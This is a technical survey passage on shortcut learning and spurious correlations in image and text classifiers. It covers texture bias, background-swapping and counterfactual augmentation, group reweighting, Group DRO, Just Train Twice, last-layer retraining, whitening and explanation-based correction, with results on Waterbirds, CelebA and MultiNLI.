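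| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, trained on images and captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard network depends mainly on local shape, such as the parts of an object, and much less on texture. Better training reduces that dependence without changing the architecture.

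These results have weaknesses too. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the filter removed only about half of the texture, and they acknowledge that shuffling creates artificial block edges that could interfere with classification. They also chose mostly images that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence, which probably contain several good cues. A network can then use shape when texture is removed, even if it would rely on texture when the two conflict.

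The two experiments therefore measure different things, and both results can be true. Part of the disagreement is also over what "texture" means. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture of many bottles side by side as a bottle texture, although each bottle has a shape. Neither experiment suggests that the standard network needs an object's overall outline, since it kept 83% of its accuracy after the coarser shuffle.

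Kim and colleagues also object that shape bias, the original test's measure, hides how rarely networks identify either cue. Because it is a ratio, a network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures scores the same as one that identifies 80% and 20%. When networks could answer with any ImageNet category, they identified the shape in only 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. On the researchers' own test, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. But the researchers selected ten categories that people recognise by shape and ten that people recognise by texture, which may partly explain why the result was near 0.5.

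The claim that ImageNet networks mainly use texture now looks too strong. It is also doubtful that texture was a shortcut, because an elephant's skin, unlike the grass under a cow, is part of the elephant. In other fields, removing texture would clearly be a mistake. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for satellite and aerial images rely heavily on texture, which often defines categories such as fields, and that many medical networks rely on colour.

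Repainting also does not remove shortcut features based on shape or position. The trees behind a landbird keep their outlines, and the stars and moons in the toy example stay in their corners.

### Swapping backgrounds

A targeted edit changes a feature that someone has identified as a shortcut. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, studied this with photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. The classifier has to name the animal in photographs from cameras that weren't in the training set. Pictures from one camera have nearly identical backgrounds, so a network can learn to associate a particular pair of trees with a particular species.

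More pictures from the same 243 training cameras wouldn't break that link, because each camera would still show its own trees and animals. Gao and colleagues show that, in a linear model, training without augmentation generalises badly when there are fewer cameras than dimensions of variation between them. Randomising the irrelevant dimensions leaves fewer to learn, so fewer cameras are enough.

The background also shows the habitat, which is useful evidence when the animal is blurred or half hidden. Wild African elephants, for example, don't live in Guatemalan forests. Randomising the whole background would remove this evidence, so Gao and colleagues cut out each animal and pasted it only onto backgrounds from cameras that had also recorded its species. This changes the trees but roughly keeps the habitat. It raised the best score on new cameras from 33.3% to 36.5%.

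They made similar edits for two other tasks. For tumour detection in tissue slides, they varied the colour of the stain, which differs between hospitals, and accuracy on slides from a new hospital rose from 75.3% to 90.5%. For birdsong, they pasted calls onto other recordings from the same region and varied the sound settings, and the score on recordings from new microphones rose from 31.8% to 37.8%. Both gains are over the best earlier result, which makes them more convincing than gains over standard training would be.

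Keeping the habitat can cause errors in other applications. The camera classifier can still use the link between habitat and species, and may well misidentify an elephant in a zoo. An equivalent rule on Waterbirds would draw each new background from pictures of the same class, which would leave 95% of the waterbirds on water and achieve almost nothing. Even a fully random swap changes only what lies outside the cut-out, so it can't remove a shortcut feature on the animal itself, such as a leg ring. It also doesn't help with a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

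### Rewriting text to flip the label

Text has no background to cut away, so Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked people to change the core feature instead. Paid workers rewrote negative film reviews as positive ones, and positive reviews as negative, without unnecessary changes. The original and the rewritten review then have opposite labels but share nearly everything else, including the film's genre. When a classifier trains on both versions, words such as "horror" and "romantic" no longer predict the verdict as they had before, and the workers don't need to know which words were the shortcut.

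A small recurrent network (a Bi-LSTM) trained on 1,707 original reviews classified 79.3% of original test reviews correctly, but only 55.7% of rewritten ones. Training on both versions raised these figures to 81.5% and 92.0%. The gap was smaller for BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text. Trained only on original reviews, BERT scored 90.2% on original test reviews and 86.1% on rewritten ones. Trained on the same total number of reviews, but with both versions included, it scored 88.5% and 95.1%.

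The same workers rewrote both the training and test reviews, so scores on other material are a fairer test. On Amazon product reviews, the recurrent network improved from 65.9% to 82.7% and BERT from 80.0% to 85.1%, again with equal amounts of data. Editing took about five minutes per review, and the whole study, which also covered pairs of sentences, cost $10,778.

Results were much worse for sentence pairs like those in MultiNLI, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from the other. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports that rewritten pairs helped no more than a similar number of ordinary new pairs, and could make models less robust on difficult examples.

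Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain why. Take the sentence "The two children near the lady are eating something". A worker can make it false by changing "eating" to "drinking", or by changing "two" to "three". If the workers only ever change verbs, the number stays the same while the label flips. The number then looks as irrelevant as a real shortcut feature, and the model learns to ignore it. The edit that breaks the link between label and shortcut also breaks the link between label and every core feature that the worker left alone. (They also proved, in a linear model, that such partial editing can be worse than none.)

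To test this, they sorted the rewritten pairs by type of edit and trained a separate model on 1,400 examples of each type. A model trained only on insertions reached 79.3% accuracy on other insertions, compared with 74.9% for a model trained on ordinary pairs. On pairs where the edit added or removed a negation, the insertion model reached 55.0%, compared with 69.3% for the ordinary model. Adding more types of edit while keeping the total number of examples fixed improved accuracy on MultiNLI. But collecting more rewritten pairs soon stopped helping, presumably because workers kept making the same few changes.

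Stronger pretraining also reduced the benefit of rewritten pairs. On MultiNLI, BERT scored about the same with rewritten pairs (60.2%) as with ordinary ones (59.7%). RoBERTa, a similar model pretrained on more text, scored lower with rewritten pairs (70.0%) than with ordinary ones (73.8%).

Rewriting even strengthened the known link between negation words and contradiction. When Joshi and He tested the models on pairs with a negation word but no contradiction, accuracy was 55.7% after training on rewritten pairs and 63.3% after training on ordinary ones. Rewriting also strengthened the link between shared words and the answer "follows", although both models scored below 10% on the test for that shortcut.

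The results may be better on film reviews because the reviews are longer. A reviewer's opinion usually shows in many places, so a worker who reverses it has to change many different words, whereas changing one word is often enough in a short sentence.

### Edits by generative models

Generative models can make such edits cheaply and could make them more varied. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) used a language model to rewrite film reviews, with fewer restrictions on how much of the text could change. Classifiers trained with these rewrites did better than those trained with human rewrites on most tests from other sources. Training with human rewrites still worked better when the test also consisted of human rewrites, perhaps only because the training and test examples were similar.

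An automatic edit can go wrong, for example by changing the bird as well as the background. *COCO-Counterfactuals* (2023) provides some evidence that moderate error rates do little harm. It added 20,892 machine-made examples to the training data of a model that matches images with captions, and matching improved significantly on ordinary test images. Using only the examples that human annotators had labelled correctly made little difference on data from other sources. The test measured matching in general, not reliance on a particular shortcut, so it doesn't show that faulty edits are harmless when the faults correlate with the label. A generator that has mostly seen ducks on water might draw less duck-like birds on land, and a classifier could learn from that flaw. Some methods therefore have a second model, or a person, judge the edited images.

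### Deleting examples

Data pruning breaks the link between the shortcut and the label by deleting training examples. On Waterbirds, deleting majority images until each class is split evenly between the two backgrounds would leave 480 of the 4,795 images, about 10%. The CelebA result described earlier shows that a small balanced subset can be enough. But this type of pruning requires group labels, and it can't help when the correlation is perfect, because every subset then has the same correlation.

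Repeating the rare images balances the groups without losing data. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, tested this on handwritten digits and two medical image datasets, including chest X-rays where the patient's sex was correlated with the diagnosis. The best models combined repetition with a training penalty that separates information about the label from information about the shortcut inside the network, and they did better than models with repetition alone. This fits the earlier margin analysis, in which copying an example does not change the max-margin solution.

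### Blending in the exceptions

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, use the exceptions to alter the majority examples. They first train a small auxiliary model, which tends to rely on shortcuts, and treat the examples it gets wrong as the minority. During the main training, each majority example $x_i$ gets a random minority partner $x_j$ with the same label. The classifier then receives a blend of their internal representations,

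$$z_i = (1-\lambda)\,f_{\text{enc}}(x_i) + \lambda\,f_{\text{enc}}(x_j),$$

where $f_{\text{enc}}$ is the part of the network that turns a text into a list of numbers, and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. Unlike mixup, the method only combines examples of the same class, so the label stays as it is.

They tested the method with BERT on three sentence-pair tasks. Average accuracy on test sets where the shortcuts fail rose from 50.7% with standard training to 67.1%, while accuracy on ordinary test data hardly changed (87.8% and 87.4%). Group DRO, which gives more weight to the group with the highest loss, reached 63.2% on the same test sets. The gain persisted in larger models. For T5-3B, with about three billion parameters, average accuracy over five test sets rose from 70.8% to 77.3%.

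The blend weakens the shortcut without removing it. Suppose the representation encodes the background as +1 for water and −1 for land. A waterbird on water, blended with a waterbird on land, has the value $1-2\lambda$, which averages 0.5 and is never negative. The sign still predicts the label as well as before, but the feature is smaller and so less available to the network. The method therefore acts more on the learner's bias than on the correlation between background and label, and the argument that using the shortcut helps no learner doesn't apply to it.

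Korakakis and colleagues' method needs no group labels, but it also relies on an auxiliary model's mistakes to identify minority examples. A mislabelled text therefore counts as a minority example, just as a true exception to the shortcut does. If a shortcut has no exceptions in the training data, no partner example can weaken it.

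## Giving more weight to the exceptions

The Waterbirds training set contains 240 images that contradict the background rule, so it already holds evidence against the shortcut. But those images account for only 5% of the terms in the average loss. If that is the main problem, giving them more weight should be enough, without making new images.

The simplest way is to weight each example by the inverse of its group's size. With $n$ training examples in $m$ groups, an example from a group of size $n_g$ gets the weight

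$$w_g = \frac{n}{m\,n_g}.$$

On Waterbirds, the weight is 4,795 / (4 × 56), or about 21, for a waterbird on land, 6.5 for a landbird on water, 1.1 for a waterbird on water and 0.34 for a landbird on land. Each group then contributes a quarter of the total weight. A rule that uses only the background is right for 95% of the unweighted data but 50% of the weighted data, which is no better than guessing. The weights remove the spurious correlation, as random backgrounds do, but the training set still has only 56 different waterbirds on land.

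### Reweighting and subsampling

Researchers often apply these weights by sampling training examples so that every group comes up equally often. *Subsampling* instead discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest one. On Waterbirds, that leaves 56 images per group, or 224 of the 4,795 training images.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that these simple methods compete with much more elaborate ones. They used Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, where the shortcut feature is the mention of a demographic group. Average worst-group accuracy was 78.8% when they subsampled the groups, 78.4% when they sampled them equally, and 80.5% with Group DRO, the best method. A pass through the data took about 5 minutes with subsampling and 39 with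 Group DRO.

Equal sampling and subsampling behave differently once a network is large enough to fit every training example. As the margin analysis showed, weights don't change the max-margin solution, but discarding examples can. The proof covers only linear classifiers, but Idrissi and colleagues saw the same pattern in deep networks. When they allowed only weak regularisation (little weight decay and no early stopping), average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points with equal sampling and by 1.5 points with subsampling.

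Early stopping helps partly because it turns equal sampling into a kind of subsampling. In one pass through Waterbirds, equal sampling draws each waterbird on land about 21 times. It makes about 1,199 draws from the 3,498 landbirds on land, including some repeats, so the pass uses only about 29% of those images, and longer training brings in the rest.

Balancing the classes instead of the groups needs no group labels. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) calls it surprisingly powerful, and in the experiments by Idrissi and colleagues it raised average worst-group accuracy from 73.5% to 76.2%. But it doesn't change the spurious correlation in Waterbirds, where 95% of the birds in each class are on their usual background. After class balancing, the background still predicts the label with 95% accuracy. Class balancing corrects the network's tendency to answer "landbird" because landbirds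 are more common. That tendency also hurts accuracy on waterbirds on land, so correcting it can raise worst-group accuracy without making the network rely less on the background.

Class balancing by subsampling did worse than standard training, averaging 69.6%. On Waterbirds, it discards about 70% of the landbirds, which leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water.

### Group DRO

Weights based on group size ignore the fact that some groups are harder to fit than others. *Group DRO* (group distributionally robust optimisation) adjusts the weights during training according to how well the network is doing on each group. Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds to study it. Let $L_g(\theta)$ be the average loss on group $g$. Standard training minimises the average over all examples, while Group DRO minimises the largest group loss:

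$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$$

The weights $q_g$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The two sides are equal because the maximum over $q$ puts all the weight on the worst group. Jumping from one worst group to the next makes training unstable, so the algorithm shifts the weights gradually. Each step has four parts:

1. Draw a group $g$ at random, and an example from that group.
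2. Multiply $q_g$ by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss on the example and $\eta$ is a small step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Take a gradient step on the example, scaled by $q_g$.

Suppose the loss stays at 2.0 for waterbirds on land and at 0.1 for the other three groups, with $\eta = 0.01$. After 100 draws from each group, the weight of waterbirds on land is $e^{1.9}$, or 6.7, times that of any other group. Its share of the total weight has risen from 25% to 69%. As the network improves on that group, its weight grows more slowly.

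If the loss is convex, the Group DRO solution minimises the weighted loss for some set of fixed weights, but finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. For neural networks, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points and one parameter. One value of the parameter keeps both losses at or below 0.6, but minimising the loss under any fixed weighting gives a value at which one of the losses is 1.0.

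The difference mattered most on MultiNLI, where worst-group accuracy was 66.4% with standard training, 64.8% with inverse-size weights and 77.7% with Group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing the groups is too drastic here because the shortcut is fairly mild. Only about 7% of the training pairs contain one of the negation words, so a classifier needs other features anyway. Subsampling, for example, would keep 9,126 of the 206,175 pairs.

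Group DRO has little effect on a network that fits every training example. All the group losses are then close to zero, including the largest, and any such network is close to optimal for both objectives. Sagawa and colleagues therefore prevented a perfect fit, either with a much stronger penalty on large weights (up to 10,000 times the usual one) or by stopping early. The table gives worst-group test accuracy:

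| | Waterbirds, standard training | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, standard training | CelebA, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Regularisation on its own reduced accuracy on the worst group. When a network can't fit every example, its errors under standard training fall mostly in the rare groups, where they add least to the average loss. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, standard training reached only 35.7% accuracy on the worst group's training images, compared with 97.5% for Group DRO.

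Small groups still tend to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a constant they tuned. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land, so training gives more weight to the smaller group. With the strong penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

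### Just Train Twice

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed a method that guesses which examples are exceptions:

1. Train a network in the standard way, but only for a limited number of passes through the data.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies (the *error set*).
3. Train a second network on the same data, with each example in the error set repeated $\lambda$ times.

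The method assumes that a network relies on the shortcut early in training, so its errors should be mostly exceptions. On Waterbirds, the method worked well when the first network trained for 40 to 60 passes through the training data. Too few or too many passes made the error set less informative, and a network that has memorised the training data makes no errors on it.

In practice, more than half of the error set for Waterbirds consisted of images that were not exceptions. Based on the rates that Liu and colleagues report, the set contained roughly 260 images. These included about 49 of the training set's 56 waterbirds on land and about 69 landbirds on water, but also about 136 waterbirds on water, whose backgrounds match their labels. Liu and colleagues think the model misclassified these because waterbirds make up only 23% of the training set.

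Those 136 images still helped, since worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7% without them. When the researchers replaced every image in the error set with a random one from the same group, accuracy hardly changed (86.0%). So the method works by changing the group proportions, and part of its benefit seems to come from balancing the classes.

Keeping the error set fixed also helps. *CVaR DRO*, a related method, focuses at every step on the examples with the highest current loss. Its worst-group accuracy on the Waterbirds dataset was 75.9%. Images of waterbirds on land made up 1% to 10% of the examples it selected, compared with 19% of the error set in Just Train Twice. When Liu and colleagues updated the Just Train Twice error set every 10 passes, worst-group accuracy dropped to 77.1%.

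### What reruns found

The original papers reported large gains over standard training. Idrissi and colleagues later reran the methods, trying 50 random combinations of training settings for each and selecting among them by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The table compares worst-group test accuracy in the original papers and in the reruns. It lists two original figures for standard training, the first from Sagawa and colleagues and the second from Liu and colleagues.

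| | Waterbirds, original | Waterbirds, rerun | CelebA, original | CelebA, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 63.7%, 72.6% | 85.5% | 47.8%, 47.2% | 79.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 85.6% | 81.1% | 75.6% |
| Equal sampling of groups | 88.0% | 87.6% | 83.3% | 84.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 87.1% | 88.9% | 86.9% |

The remedies scored about the same or somewhat lower, but standard training scored far higher. On Waterbirds, Group DRO's advantage over standard training shrank from 28 points to less than two, and Just Train Twice's advantage disappeared. On CelebA, Group DRO still beat standard training by seven points. Just Train Twice scored below standard training there, though its score varied a lot between runs (a standard deviation of 7.7 points).

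Much of the original gain on the two image datasets therefore seems to have come from weak baselines. The gain on MultiNLI remained, with Group DRO scoring 78.0% and standard training 67.6%. Idrissi and colleagues also ask whether the benchmarks are too easy, since subsampling, which used 224 images per run, reached 89.1% on Waterbirds, the best score of any method they ran.

### Invariant risk minimisation

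Another objective uses *environments*, parts of the training data collected under different conditions, such as photographs from different cameras. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) looks for features $\Phi$ on which a single classifier $\beta$ is optimal in every environment at once. In Colored MNIST, colour matches the label more often in one part of the training data than in the other, so the best use of colour differs between the two, while a rule based on shape is equally reliable in both. The practical version of the method minimises

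$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}}\Big[R^e(\Phi,\beta)+\lambda\,\big\lVert\nabla_{\!\beta}R^e(\Phi,\beta)\big\rVert^2\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of environments and $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. The second term is zero when no small change to the classifier would improve it in that environment. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved that in a linear model this approach needs more environments than there are dimensions of features that vary between them. With fewer, the solution relies on those features. In the non-linear case, a classifier can come close to optimal on the objective and still behave like a standard one on test data that differ enough from all the training environments. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, add that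 the practical version can miss the intended features even in very simple problems with unlimited data, and that it is extremely sensitive to which examples happen to be in the sample.

### Retraining only the last layer

All of these methods train the whole network differently, on the assumption that standard training produces the wrong features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that the features are mostly fine. In their view, a network learns to recognise both the bird and the background, but its final linear layer gives the background too much weight.

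They trained ResNet-50 networks on several versions of Waterbirds and tested them twice, once on ordinary test images and once on the same birds against plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
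| Birds on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without any exceptions recognised birds on a grey background about as well as the others did. It could therefore tell the birds apart, but on ordinary images the background often influenced its prediction more than the bird did.

These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many kinds of bird, so they may have learned the bird features there. To check, Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the test without pretraining. They used pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with a simple digit on top as the shortcut feature and a harder image below as the core feature. When the top digit always matched the label, the networks relied on it completely and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. But a new linear classifier, fitted to the networks' internal features on balanced data, could recover the core feature when it was another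 digit or an item of clothing, though it did much worse with cars and trucks. When 1% of the networks' training pictures were exceptions, the new classifier recovered the core feature almost perfectly in all three cases.

This qualifies the finding that simple features crowd out complex ones. In these pictures, they did so mostly in the last layer, except when the core feature was much more complex and the training data contained no exceptions.

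*Deep Feature Reweighting* (DFR) applies the diagnosis in three steps:

1. Train a network on all the data in the standard way.
2. Discard its last layer and keep the rest fixed.
3. Fit a new last layer on a small set of examples with equal numbers from each group.

Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the new layer by ordinary logistic regression on the network's features, with a penalty that pushes many of the weights to zero. To use more of the data, they fitted it on ten random balanced subsets of the validation set and averaged the weights. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI and from 55.6% to 70.1% on CivilComments. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

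The baselines are again lower than in the reruns by Idrissi and colleagues, so the gains over a well-tuned network would probably be smaller. A better comparison is the network trained on the balanced version of Waterbirds, which reached 91.9%. Retraining one layer did about as well as training the whole network on data without the spurious correlation.

The balanced examples should be ones that the network hasn't trained on. Kirichenko and colleagues got worse results when they reused training images, probably because the network had already memorised the exceptions among them. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen (2022) applies the same idea by training the features on one part of the training data and the last layer on another. This method did better than Group DRO and Just Train Twice in most comparisons.

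*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group* (2023) reports that retraining the last layer on class-balanced data, without group labels, reached on average 94% of DFR's worst-group accuracy across four datasets, compared with 76% without class balancing. A large part of the gain in worst-group accuracy can therefore come from correcting class imbalance, which doesn't require group labels.

*Automatic Feature Reweighting*, a later variant of DFR, also doesn't need a balanced set. It retrains the last layer on held-out examples and gives each one a weight proportional to $e^{-\gamma p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the original network assigned to the correct label. With $\gamma = 4$, an example at $p = 0.05$ counts about 43 times as much as one at $p = 0.99$. Like Just Train Twice, it uses the network's errors as a proxy for membership in the minority groups.

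A new last layer can use only the features that the earlier layers provide. Kirichenko and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and retrained its last layer on the repainted images of Stylized-ImageNet. Its shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on those images gave 81.4%. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) reports that DFR could improve accuracy on the worst group in medical data, but that the model remained susceptible to spurious correlations. High worst-group accuracy after retraining therefore does not prove that the classifier has stopped using the shortcut.

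### Whitening the features first

If the last layer is the problem, it may be possible to fit a better one without group labels. The whitening method of Holstege and colleagues does this by removing the max-margin classifier's bias towards high-variance features. It centres the features, rotates them into uncorrelated directions, divides each direction by its standard deviation, and then trains a new last layer on the result. For a linear classifier on centred features, spectral decoupling does the same thing, because penalising the scores amounts to whitening the features and then applying an ordinary weight penalty.

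Holstege and colleagues analysed a model in which the core feature is the label plus noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The shortcut feature has the same amount of noise, agrees with the label in a share $\kappa$ of the examples, and may be on any scale. With $\rho = 2\kappa - 1$, and with more noise features than examples, they proved that the influence of each feature on the score after whitening approaches

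$$\text{core: } \frac{1+\sigma^2-\rho^2}{(1+\sigma^2)^2-\rho^2}, \qquad \text{shortcut: } \frac{\rho\,\sigma^2}{(1+\sigma^2)^2-\rho^2}.$$

The scale of the shortcut feature no longer matters. If the shortcut agrees with the label in 90% of cases, it has about 2% as much influence as the core feature when $\sigma$ is 0.1, and 59% as much when $\sigma$ is 1. The same coefficients give the best linear fit to the training distribution by squared error. In this model, whitening therefore removes the learner's bias toward large features but keeps the reliance on the shortcut that the best fit requires. Only a change to the data, such as balancing the groups so that $\rho$ is zero, removes the rest.

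The two remedies can therefore complement each other. Whitening improved DFR on Waterbirds, where the validation set had only 13 waterbirds on land, so each balanced fit could use at most 52 images. On CelebA and MultiNLI, the differences were not statistically significant. Whitening can inflate directions that are mostly noise, especially when there are about as many features as examples, so Holstege and colleagues use an adjusted estimate of the variances. A more basic limitation is that whitening shrinks high-variance features, and the core feature is sometimes one of them.

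### Which group labels each method needs

Many methods that train without group labels still need them for *model selection*, which means choosing the training settings and when to stop training.

| Method | Group labels for training | Group labels for model selection |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing the classes | None | Yes |
| Balancing the groups | Every training example | Yes |
| Group DRO | Every training example | Yes |
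| Just Train Twice | None | Yes |
| Invariant risk minimisation | None, but an environment label for every example | No agreed procedure |
| DFR | A small balanced set | Yes, from the same set if necessary |
| Automatic Feature Reweighting | None | Yes |
| Whitening | None | None |

Having group labels for model selection can matter more than the choice of method. In the reruns by Idrissi and colleagues, the best and worst of seven methods, including standard training, were 11 points apart in average worst-group accuracy. Selecting models by average accuracy instead, which needs no group labels, lowered the scores by 10 to 24 points, and by 20 for Just Train Twice. In the original experiments by Liu and colleagues, the same change lowered that method's worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Selection by average accuracy tends to favour longer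 training and weaker penalties, which is when extra weight on the exceptions has the least effect.

Nearly every method uses a validation set with group labels, so Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that it makes sense to train on those labels too, as DFR does, instead of using them only to compare settings.

The number of labels can be small. Just Train Twice reached 86.9% on Waterbirds when Liu and colleagues tuned it on 119 images, a tenth of the validation set, but fell to 76.0% with half as many. Those images were balanced between backgrounds within each class. A skewed set of 119 images would include only one or two waterbirds on land, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* found model selection unreliable when minority examples are that scarce. The validation labels also specify which shortcut to correct, as Zheng, Ye and Zhang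 (2025) point out in *ShortcutProbe*.

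## Letting a person correct the model's explanations

When a classifier labels a duck on a lake "waterbird" because of the lake, the answer is correct, so checking it against the label doesn't expose the fault. Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, call such a prediction "right for the wrong reasons" and argue that a person who can see what the prediction relies on can notice and correct the mistake.

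*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes a toy dataset that shows why labels may not be enough. Its pictures are 5 by 5 pixels in four colours. In one class, the four corners have the same colour and the middle three pixels of the top row all have different colours. In the other class, neither is true. The two rules always agree, so the labels don't favour either one and there are no exceptions to reweight. Standard training always produced a network that used the corners. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, the network learned the other rule.

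Explanations also change what people believe about a model. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students a simulated learner whose predictions improved over five rounds. When the students saw only the predictions, 35% believed the learner had learned the correct rule. When they saw the same predictions with explanations that came to highlight the right pixels, 65% believed it, compared with 12% when the explanations never highlighted those pixels.

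### The four modules

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) divides explanatory interactive learning (XIL) into four modules: Select, Explain, Obtain and Revise.

*Select* chooses which photographs the person will see, either at random or by some rule. Interactive learning systems often choose the examples on which the model has the lowest confidence. This may miss shortcuts, because a classifier that relies on water will have high confidence on a photograph of a duck on a lake.

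*Explain* gives the classifier's prediction, "waterbird", and an attribution map with high scores on the lake and low scores on the duck.

*Obtain* collects the person's feedback. The person confirms the label and marks the lake as irrelevant, and the program turns this into a *mask*, a grid with a 1 for each lake pixel and a 0 for every other pixel. Under Teso and Kersting's method, the person would have needed to give only the right label if the label had been wrong, and nothing if the label and the map had both been right.

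The *Revise* step retrains the classifier using the mask. Some methods add a penalty to the loss, and others add new training images. The loop then continues with other photographs until the classifier is good enough or the budget for feedback runs out. Each mask covers only one photograph, but the classifier uses the same weights for every photograph, so correcting it on one can reduce its reliance on water in others.

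### How the explanations are computed

A method that computes attribution maps is called an *explainer*. XIL studies mostly use three.

*Input gradients* measure how much the model's output would change if one pixel changed slightly. They are fast to compute, and Ross and colleagues needed only about 45 microseconds on a laptop for each explanation of a small digit classifier. But gradients for single pixels can be hard to interpret, and when an input is far from the decision boundary, they can be close to zero even for pixels that matter.

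*GradCAM* uses the *feature maps* in the last convolutional layer of an image network, which are coarse grids that show where in the image the network has detected some pattern. It weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The explanation shows larger regions instead of single pixels, but its edges are imprecise.

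*LIME* needs only the model's outputs, so it works with any classifier. It divides the image into patches, hides random combinations of them and records how the prediction changes. It then fits a simple linear model to these results and uses each patch's weight as its score. This took Ross and colleagues about 1.5 seconds per digit. Because the combinations are random, two runs can give different explanations for the same prediction. Teso and Kersting ran LIME ten times and kept the parts it identified most often.

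### Penalising the wrong reasons

Most XIL methods add a term to the loss:

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{pred}}\big(f_\theta(X),y\big)+\lambda\,L_{\text{exp}}\big(\text{expl}_\theta(X),\text{expl}_X\big)$$

The first term is the usual prediction error. The second is the *explanation error*, which compares the model's explanation, $\text{expl}_\theta(X)$, with the person's feedback, $\text{expl}_X$. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the explanation error.

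*Right for the Right Reasons* (RRR), the method of Ross and colleagues, uses input gradients and penalises them wherever the mask $A$ is 1:

$$L_{\text{exp}}=\sum_n\sum_d\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2$$

Here $x_{nd}$ is pixel $d$ of image $n$, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability that the model gives to class $k$.

A linear classifier with two inputs shows what the penalty does. Let the score be $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ is the core feature and $x_2$ the shortcut feature, and take the gradient of the score as the explanation. The gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$ for every input. The person marks the second input as irrelevant, so the mask is (0, 1) and only $w_2$ remains. The penalty for each example is

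$$\lambda\,w_2^2.$$

(RRR itself uses log-probabilities. With two classes, the gradient on the masked input is then $(1-2p)\,w_2$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of one class. For confident predictions, its size is close to that of $w_2$.)

In the earlier example where every training input was $(y, 3y)$, the max-margin weights were proportional to (1, 3), and only an exception in the data could change that. Adding the penalty to the squared length of the weight vector gives a different problem: minimise $w_1^2+(1+\lambda)w_2^2$ subject to $w_1+3w_2\ge 1$. The solution satisfies

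$$\frac{w_2}{w_1}=\frac{3}{1+\lambda}.$$

Without the penalty, the ratio is 3. Once $\lambda$ is above 8, the classifier classifies even the flipped input (1, −3) correctly. The mask supplies information missing from the data, although the shortcut's weight never reaches exactly zero.

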